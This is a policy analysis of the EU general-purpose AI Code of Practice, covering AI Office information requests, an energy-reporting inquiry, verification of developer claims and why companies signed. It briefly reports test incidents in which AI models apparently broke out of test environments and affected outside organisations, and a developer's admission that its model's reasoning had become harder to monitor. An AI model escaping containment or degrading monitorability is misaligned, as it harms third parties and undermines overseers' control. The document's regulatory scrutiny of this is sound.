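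In the autumn, the Commission's AI Office sent the companies requests for information after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

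In November, the news service Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what lay behind reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

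It is unclear how many rounds of questions there were. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the breaches to October and describes similar questions, so the November report may concern the same requests or a follow-up. Nobody has publicly confirmed that either company received the August letters.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

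Lawyers questioned in October whether the AI Act's rules applied to the two companies' incidents, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Both sides have reasonable arguments. A research exemption would mean little if the AI Office could fine a company for anything that went wrong in a laboratory. But these tests affected organisations that had no part in the research, and a developer that can't contain a model during testing may not understand its risks well enough to release it.

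The companies' signatures probably won't decide the question. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the AI Act, but a voluntary promise can't extend the Act to activities it exempts. Signing does help the AI Office, because it can compare what happened with the safety framework the company had to submit.

The incidents do not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the code, either, because signatories did not promise that nothing would go wrong. The AI Office would have to show that a company had failed to meet one of its commitments, for example by ignoring a known weakness in its test environment.

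### How the AI Office has treated companies that did not sign

The Commission had warned that non-signatories might face more requests for information. There is too little public evidence to tell whether they have.

Some companies outside the code almost certainly received a request. The Commission's list has 21 signatories plus xAI, so even if all of them received one, at least nine other companies did too. A few of these could be signatories that asked not to be listed. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said in October that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, and none of the well-known Chinese developers is on the list.

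Mätzler writes that only developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. This is the clearest reported difference in the questions, and it is unrelated to signing.

Virkkunen also told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Signatories had more opportunities for such dialogue through the Taskforce, so signing may have helped some of them avoid a formal request. But companies could also talk to the AI Office without signing, and Virkkunen did not name the developers she meant.

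Meta would be the best test of what signing has meant. Borak includes it among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents before the August requests. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. If any questions the Commission put to Meta became public, outsiders could compare them with those put to OpenAI and Anthropic after their own incidents.

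So far, the two companies known to have faced the most detailed questions are both signatories. Their incidents explain the questions much better than their signatures do, but signing the code did not protect them from scrutiny.

### The inquiry into energy reporting

A signatory could also keep every commitment in the code and still fail to comply with the law, if the code requires less than the law does. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into a possible case of this on 19 February 2026.

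The complaint came from a member of the European Parliament. The AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development. According to the European Ombudsman, the code appears to excuse them from this in certain circumstances. The provision appears to be the late change for developers that can't estimate the energy used in training.

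The member of parliament had first asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the AI Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. By that reasoning, a faulty provision could remain as long as the rest of the code was good enough. Although independent experts wrote the text, the Commission could presumably have asked for a correction before approving it.

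The Ombudswoman asked the Commission to respond on energy reporting and to explain why it thought it had no power to assess individual parts of the code. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March 2026. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the code general validity across the EU through a formal legal act, as the member of parliament had suggested. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act has since removed that option.

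If a signatory trained its model on rented computers and the owner won't disclose how much electricity they used, the signatory can follow the code by recording that it can't make an estimate and listing the missing information. But if the AI Act requires an estimate anyway, following the code doesn't meet the signatory's legal duty.

In principle, the Commission could then find an infringement. A large fine seems unlikely, since the Commission itself had assessed the code as adequate. The Commission would do better to ask the signatory for a rough estimate and correct the code at its next review.

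The Commission might never find the gap in an ordinary check, however, because it focuses on whether signatories adhere to the code. A non-signatory missing the same data would have to convince the AI Office that its documentation satisfied the AI Act. Signing could therefore amount to a small exemption from the law, and the Ombudswoman has good reason to press the Commission on this.

### Checking what developers declare

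An outside reviewer could score some of the code's commitments from public information, such as whether a signatory has published information about its crawlers or named a contact for copyright complaints. The Safety and Security chapter is much harder to assess because the reports on new models are confidential. A score based on published safety frameworks would mostly measure how well companies describe their procedures.

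Even the AI Office depends heavily on the developers' own judgement. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies make many value judgements that look purely technical. One example is from OpenAI's published report on its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous request, testers could not tell whether it was unable or unwilling to comply. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, which means it assumed the model had the ability.

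This was the cautious choice, but a different one could have changed the result. In an invented example, a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 30. Counting refusals as successes gives a score of 70%, while counting them as failures gives 40%. With a threshold of 50%, the same model would be judged dangerous under the first method and acceptable under the second.

In the same report, OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment, or tendency to act as its developer intends. OpenAI said it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor that reasoning. The code requires a company to justify such a decision, but the company sets the criteria and largely decides how much justification is enough.

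Martino Lena also points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in its work. The lack of access did not necessarily breach the code, since a signatory can use other qualified evaluators and may qualify for an exception, but it shows how much a company can still decide for itself.

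She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where companies must make such choices. Each developer would record its decision at each point and the principles behind it. The AI Office could compare companies and question the outliers, but it would not prescribe the decisions. This would take fairly few resources and make the refusal problem easy to spot, though it would not show whether a company had reported its test results honestly.

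In November 2026, three AI policy and safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, addressed that problem more directly in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. According to Uuk, the organisations argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

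The letter's signatories also called for full enforcement of the AI Act and the code. They wanted the Commission to use its stronger powers, from testing models to imposing fines and removing models from the market, if the replies to the information requests were inadequate. They supported Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

Checking evaluation results is the most useful of these proposals for the code. The AI Office could repeat a sample of a developer's tests and see whether the results were similar. It would need skilled staff, computing power and access to the right version of the model. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. These teams could see decisions as companies made them, but they might become too close to the people they were meant to check.

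The Commission had already answered part of the criticism. Regnier said in September that it could evaluate models and demand safeguards, and the new scientific adviser should help it do so. In its August requests, the Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators. The answers are again the companies' own declarations, but companies can be fined for misleading answers. The Commission said in December that it had so far "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had not yet used its power to test their models.

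## Did taking part predict signing?

Taking part in the drafting was a poor predictor of which developers signed. Corporate Europe Observatory named eleven companies that the AI Office had reportedly invited to the provider workshops. Six are full signatories on the European Commission's September 2026 list: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The other five, Meta, Apple, Hugging Face, SoftBank and Silo AI, are not on it.

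The split is similar to what tossing a coin for each company would produce. But the eleven companies are only about a third of those invited, and some of the absent ones had little reason to sign.

### The cases side by side

The table sorts developers by how much access they had to the chairs. Developers invited to the provider workshops had the most, followed by those that were only members of the plenary, and then those with no known part in the drafting. A developer could sign in full, sign in part, openly refuse or stay silent.

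| Developer | Part in the drafting | Response | What it asked for | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Invited to workshops | Signed in full | Lighter copyright duties; discrimination off the main risk list; no compulsory outside testing | Dataset checks dropped and discrimination moved; outside testing stayed |
| Microsoft | Invited to workshops | Signed in full | Much the same, and later manipulation off the main list too | Much the same; manipulation stayed |
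| OpenAI, Amazon | Invited to workshops | Signed in full | A text "as simple as possible" | 12 commitments, down from 18 in March 2025 |
| Anthropic | Invited to workshops | Signed in full | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral | Invited to workshops | Signed in full | A two-year delay to the AI Act | No delay |
| IBM | Unclear | Signed in full | A text "as simple as possible" | 12 commitments, down from 18 |
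| Aleph Alpha | Took part, at least in the plenary | Listed as a full signatory | Unclear | Says it "helped shape" the code |
| xAI | None known | Signed one chapter | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Invited to workshops | Refused openly | Significant changes, then a pause in the AI Act | Some changes; no pause |
| Apple, Hugging Face, SoftBank, Silo AI | Invited to workshops | Silent | Unclear | Unclear |
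| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu | None known | Silent | Unclear | Unclear |

No developer is publicly known to have been at the middle level of participation, sitting in the plenary without a workshop invitation. Aleph Alpha may have been, but the AI Office may have invited it to the workshops as well. We therefore can't make the most useful comparison, between developers that met the chairs privately and developers that only commented along with everyone else.

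An invitation is also a rough measure of taking part. MLex's *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice* reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta were among those invited to the first closed workshop in October 2024, but an invited company could have skipped it or attended without speaking.

### What the numbers allow

The full list of invited companies does not appear to be public, but the investigation's figures allow a rough estimate of how many there were. Fifteen American companies made up "nearly half" of the total, so the AI Office invited at least 31 companies and probably not many more than 35. The investigation also counted nearly 400 approved organisations, about 350 of which had no access to the workshops. That leaves around 50, which is a looser upper limit.

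At least six of the 31 invited companies signed in full, and at most 21 did, because the list has only 21 full signatories. The share that signed in full is therefore between 19% and 68%.

The top of that range is unlikely because it assumes that the AI Office invited every company now on the list, including obscure firms like Open Hippo and one that joined only in summer 2026, AI Studio Delta. Adding the eight small firms that have since left the list could raise the maximum to 26 of 31, but most of them would probably have struggled to qualify for the workshops.

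The range for American companies is narrower. Eight well-known American companies are on the list: the five already named, plus IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER. Even if the AI Office invited all eight, at least seven of the fifteen American invitees did not sign in full, so between a third and just over half did. These figures could be slightly off if one of the obscure firms is American, or if a signatory asked the Commission not to publish its name. Still, they suggest that taking part in the workshops was not enough to persuade a company to sign.

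Testing whether taking part *predicted* signing also requires the signing rate among developers that the AI Office did not invite, and nobody knows how many of those there are. Suppose it invited 33 developers and left out 60 others (the 60 is invented). The published list would then fit either of two opposite results. If 18 of the invited companies and three of the rest signed, the rates are 55% and 5%, and invited companies were much more likely to sign. If six of the invited companies and 15 of the rest signed, the rates are 18% and 25%, and invited companies were slightly less likely to sign.

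Even a strong correlation between taking part and signing would not show why developers signed. The companies that qualified for the workshops had models on the EU market or on the way there, which is itself a reason to sign. Euronews also described the last workshop as an effort to convince companies to sign, so a developer that attended might have signed because it heard a good case for signing, not because it thought the drafting was fair.

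Among the best-known developers, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta were all invited, so the invitation can't explain why Meta decided differently from the other six about signing.

### Companies that neither signed nor explained

The silent companies make six out of eleven look worse than it is, because for some of them signing would have changed very little.

SoftBank is best known as an investor, and in AI as OpenAI's lead partner in the $500 billion Stargate project. Hugging Face mainly runs a platform where others publish their models. Its own models are open, and the AI Act already exempts open models below the systemic-risk threshold from most of the documentation duties. The American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish company, in 2024, so Silo AI may no longer have been able to decide for itself whether to sign by the time the code was ready.

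Apple's behaviour is harder to explain. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) write in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* that Apple has invested less in AI than its competitors because it earns most of its money from hardware. But it builds its own models, sells devices across the EU and has plenty of lawyers. It could have signed easily or refused as publicly as Meta did. It seems to have done neither, perhaps because it saw no benefit in drawing attention to a question nobody was pressing it on.

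Excluding SoftBank, Hugging Face and Silo AI as companies with little at stake raises the share that signed from 55% (six of 11) to 75% (six of eight). Whether to exclude them is a judgement, and in a sample this small, counting or leaving out two or three companies can change the answer.

None of the prominent Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, is on the list of signatories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how outsiders could inspect AI companies, names Chinese companies and Meta as the notable non-signatories. It is not publicly known whether any of the Chinese developers took part in the drafting. The rules allowed them to, and they could be among the unnamed participants on the workshop list.

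The absence of Chinese developers from the signatories is therefore weak evidence. It fits the theory that participation leads to acceptance if they stayed out of the drafting, but counts against it if they attended. They also had other reasons not to sign. Many publish their models' weights, so some would gain little from the Transparency chapter, and the Safety and Security chapter would have them send confidential reports on their most advanced models to a foreign regulator. Several have reportedly received binding requests for information from the AI Office even though they didn't sign.

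### Did the most active developers sign?

How much effort a company put into the drafting might be a better measure of taking part than whether it was invited. A company that spends months arguing over the text has more invested in it and might feel more bound by the result.

Germany's lobby register gives some idea of the effort, though it covers papers sent to German politicians and ministries, not to the chairs. Google Germany listed six papers on the code, totalling 130 pages, sent between October 2024 and February 2025. It sent the first on 23 October, the day of the first provider workshop. The longest, at 102 pages, went out on 15 January 2025, the deadline for written comments on the second draft, so it may well be a copy of Google's comments. Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists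 seven papers, totalling 37 pages, on the AI Act as a whole.

Meta was also active, but it put more of its effort into changing the law. Oleart and Flores Moleón write that the technology industry spends more on lobbying in Brussels than any other, and they name Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google among the biggest spenders. Three of those five signed, so heavy spending on lobbying didn't guarantee signing.

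The companies' opinions of the procedure would be more useful than their level of participation, since procedural legitimacy depends on whether participants consider the process fair. The little evidence available is mixed. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other groups heavily outweighed developers, though it later signed the code. In February 2025 it passed on the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, in which a group of unnamed developers thanked the chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft. The complaint may have been tactical, and the thanks may have been mere politeness.

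The rightsholders, who took part in large numbers and rejected the result, are a further reason to doubt that participation did much by itself.

### What the rival explanations predict

Scholars have so far written more about how companies shaped the code than about why each one signed. Oleart and Flores Moleón compared the wording of the code, the AI Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. They concluded that large technology companies had become co-producers of the rules as well as their subjects, and that the industry risked capturing its regulator. If so, one would expect the companies to be broadly content with a text they had helped to produce. But this conclusion concerns the system as a whole and does not explain why Google accepted the text while Meta, with similar resources and access, did not.

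Five other explanations are more specific. The table shows what each one, taken alone, would predict for three companies that made different decisions about signing.

| Explanation | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier enforcement for signatories | Signs everything | Signs everything | Signs everything |
| Existing safety work makes signing cheap | Signs the safety chapter | Signs the safety chapter | Signs the safety chapter |
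| Fear of copyright claims | Leaves out copyright | Leaves out copyright | Leaves out copyright |
| Concessions won during drafting | Signs | No clear prediction | Signs |
| American politics | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| **What happened** | **Signed everything** | **Signed only the safety chapter** | **Signed nothing** |

No single explanation accounts for what all three companies did. Most explanations predict that the three would act alike, because the companies are similar in the ways those explanations consider relevant. Explaining why they acted differently requires combining explanations or finding a way the companies differed before they decided.

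### Easier dealings with the AI Office

The most common explanation is that companies signed to reduce their legal risk. Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* compares the code to what American regulators call a safe harbour. The regulator describes conduct that will keep a company out of trouble, without spelling out everything that would get it into trouble, and companies follow that description because they are uncertain and risk-averse. Chatham House similarly wrote in August 2025 that many companies had protested but were willing to sign rather than risk breaking the law or damaging their reputations.

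This fits the majority well. It explains why Google, Microsoft and Mistral could all complain about the rules and still sign, and it holds even if none of them liked the drafting.

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than the comparison to a safe harbour suggests. Wharton and *Frontier AI Auditing* both write that signatories are presumed to comply with the law, but the AI Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. A small company relying on such summaries could easily overestimate how much legal protection it gained by signing, though the lawyers at Google or Meta presumably did not.

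Just after the code came out, Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, the trade association, said that without improvements signatories would remain "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories", according to Agence Europe. There is some logic to this, because a signatory takes on specific promises, while a company outside the code can look for an easier way to meet the same duty. But the association's members include Amazon and Google, which signed within three weeks, as well as Apple and Meta, which did not. If Amazon and Google believed there was a disadvantage, they evidently didn't find it decisive.

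Meta is the hardest case for this explanation. Fines depend on turnover, so Meta had about as much to fear as its large competitors, and it had as much to gain from a predictable regulator. The explanation works only if Meta saw the future differently from them, for instance if it expected the EU to postpone the rules.

### Existing safety work

A developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities has less to change. On the day the code was published, an article in Tech Policy Press argued against delaying the rules partly because they "reflect what many companies already do".

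OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fit this explanation, and so does xAI's unusual decision to sign only the safety chapter. That chapter looks like the hardest of the three, but xAI had published a draft risk management framework in February 2025, so it could accept the chapter without starting from nothing.

But Meta had published its own safety framework in the same month, with thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. If existing work were enough to make a developer sign, Meta would have signed at least that chapter, as xAI did. Meta's open models would have made some of the commitments harder to keep, but Mistral had the same problem and signed.

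The Transparency chapter provides another test of this explanation. If companies signed because they were already open about their models, signatories should score better on independent measures of openness. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public authorities, compared 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories' models averaged 27.6 for transparency and the others 26.3, a very small difference.

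The breakdown by subject is more interesting:

| Subject | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Signatories did better than non-signatories on only one subject, how people may use the model. They did worse on training data and energy, which the code's documentation form covers. *MÖVE* attributes this to the larger share of open models among the non-signatories, since publishing a model's weights more or less forces the developer to document how it is built.

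*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies rather than individual models, also found large differences among both signatories and non-signatories. IBM signed and scored well. AI21 Labs scored well without signing, but four other non-signatories scored low. The index counts xAI as a low-scoring signatory, but xAI refused the Transparency chapter, so its score is what the low-cost explanation would predict.

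The index was compiled largely before the code could have changed companies' habits, so it is a fair test of what they were doing beforehand. Both measures are limited because they cover what companies publish, while the code mostly asks for documents that only the AI Office will see. Even so, there is no sign that the companies that would have found the Transparency chapter easiest to follow were the ones that signed it.

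### Copyright

Fear of copyright claims best explains xAI's decision. It doesn't explain why the company left out the Transparency chapter too, unless xAI also worried about recording where its training data came from.

Google warned in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that the second draft's rules on opt-outs and purchased datasets would create "substantial liability risk", which suggested that it would not sign the copyright chapter. Of the two sets of rules, the final text kept the one on opt-outs, but Google still signed the chapter, probably because proving its compliance separately would have cost more.

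Meta could have left out just this chapter, as xAI did.

### Concessions

Whether a company signed may have depended on whether it got what it wanted. Microsoft is the best test of this because its requests at two stages of the drafting are public.

In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page paper from February 2025, Microsoft asked for the removal of the checks on datasets and the duty to ensure lawful access. It also objected to a fixed percentage of engineering hours for risk assessment, reports every six months, and "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators. The third draft met most of these requests, at least in part.

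It then asked for more. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which Microsoft sent to the German economics ministry on 8 April, welcomed the improvements and set out a new list:

- make outside assessment voluntary;
- take harmful manipulation off the main list of risks;
- stop requiring reports on "near-misses", in which nothing has yet gone seriously wrong;
- test models only in the languages that the developer claims to support;
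- drop the detailed qualifications, such as a doctorate, for a company's own evaluation teams.

Microsoft asked for harmful manipulation to be taken off the main list, arguing that the risk was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, depended heavily on how a product used the model, and was therefore hard to measure in the model itself. The developers had made the same argument about discrimination in their joint paper in February, in almost the same words, and the chairs took discrimination off the list two weeks later. But they kept harmful manipulation on it, so the argument can't have decided both cases. The chairs may have thought it was true of discrimination but not of manipulation, or the protests over the third draft may have made them unwilling to shorten the list again.

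Microsoft also did not get its other main request, on outside assessment, although the chairs narrowed that requirement. It probably did better on the general style of the safety chapter. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed the final text's focus on results instead of prescribed methods and its lighter treatment of third-party datasets, but criticized the new paperwork for rightsholders' complaints.

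Microsoft signed without getting two of its most recent requests. Google signed a text whose copyright chapter had become stricter since March. Both may have needed concessions before they would sign, but we can't know whether either would have signed the second draft, and both had good reason to suggest that they wouldn't.

Concessions can't explain why Meta stayed out, because every developer was offered the same text. The companies must have differed in what they would accept. In April, with many complaints still unresolved, Microsoft wrote that it saw potential for the code to be "an agile and practical method" of showing compliance. In May, Meta told the German government that the code's problems came from the AI Act itself. Both companies took part in the workshops, so the difference between these papers, written before the final text, was a better guide to what each would do than participation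 was.

That guide is not fully reliable. Mistral also wanted the law delayed, yet it was the first leading developer to commit to the code. But Mistral had asked for more time, whereas Meta later asked the Commission to remove the rules on general-purpose models from the Act.

### Politics

Nemitz and Oueslati argued in June 2025 that American companies were threatening not to sign in order to show support for the Trump administration, which opposed European digital rules. The timing gave their argument some support, since the administration was threatening tariffs. Even after the EU and the United States reached a trade deal that summer, the US commerce secretary did not rule out further talks on what he called Europe's "attack on our tech companies", Chatham House reported.

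This was probably not the main consideration, because at least eight American companies signed. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the US government, and none of them seems to have thought that signing would ruin the relationship.

Nemitz and Oueslati also made a different prediction, which has held up better. They wrote that companies tend to declare new rules impossible and then comply with them. Google once said it could not handle requests to remove personal information from its search results, and now processes them routinely. Carmakers did something similar with emission limits. Google first "cast doubt" and later signed, which fits this pattern closely. Microsoft fits it nearly as well, but Meta does not so far.

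Politics may have affected the text more than the signatures. The parliamentary negotiator Brando Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weakening of the third draft. If he was right, pressure from Washington made the code easier for American companies to sign, rather than leading them to refuse.

### The likeliest combination

For a large company that meant to keep selling models in Europe, signing was the cheaper and safer option, whatever it thought of the text. This is enough to explain why Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed, without considering the workshops. The exceptions probably had different reasons: copyright for xAI, its campaign against the law for Meta, and how little they had to gain for SoftBank, Hugging Face and Silo AI. Apple's decision is still hard to explain.

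This account deserves little confidence because it was put together after the event and uses almost as many reasons as there are exceptions. It can be tested when the Commission revises the code and signatories have to decide whether to sign the new version. If convenience keeps them in the code, most will sign again even if they dislike how the revision was done, but if fair treatment mattered to them, some should decline to sign after a badly run revision.

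Taking part could still have encouraged signing by making the code more workable. Developers told the chairs which figures they could not produce and which measures clashed with their security. Without their input, the code might have been so impractical that proving compliance separately looked easier than signing. If so, the workshops helped to win signatures from all the signatories, including those that never attended, and comparing participants with non-participants would not reveal this effect.

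### The disinformation code

An older EU code gives some idea of how long acceptance lasts. The Code of Practice on Disinformation, first agreed in 2018 and strengthened in 2022, contains voluntary commitments for online platforms, advertisers and fact-checkers. The signatories wrote the 2022 version themselves, following guidance from the Commission. They had a much larger role than AI developers had in 2024 and 2025, when independent experts wrote the general-purpose AI code.

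Twitter helped write the EU's strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation and signed it in June 2022. Elon Musk bought the company that October, and it left the code in May 2023. By then, most of the senior staff who had negotiated the commitments had gone. If taking part does create a sense of obligation, a company may lose it when the people who took part leave.

Google stayed in the disinformation code, and a later report it filed under that code covers its work on AI-generated content, including its release of SynthID's text watermarking as open source. So the companies that wrote this code together also made different choices about it later, and again the difference had little to do with who had taken part in the drafting.

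Twitter left about three months before the EU's binding rules for very large platforms began to apply to it, and the Commission responded that it would still have to follow them. Signatories of the general-purpose AI code could also leave and would still have their legal duties, but none of the large ones had left by September 2026.
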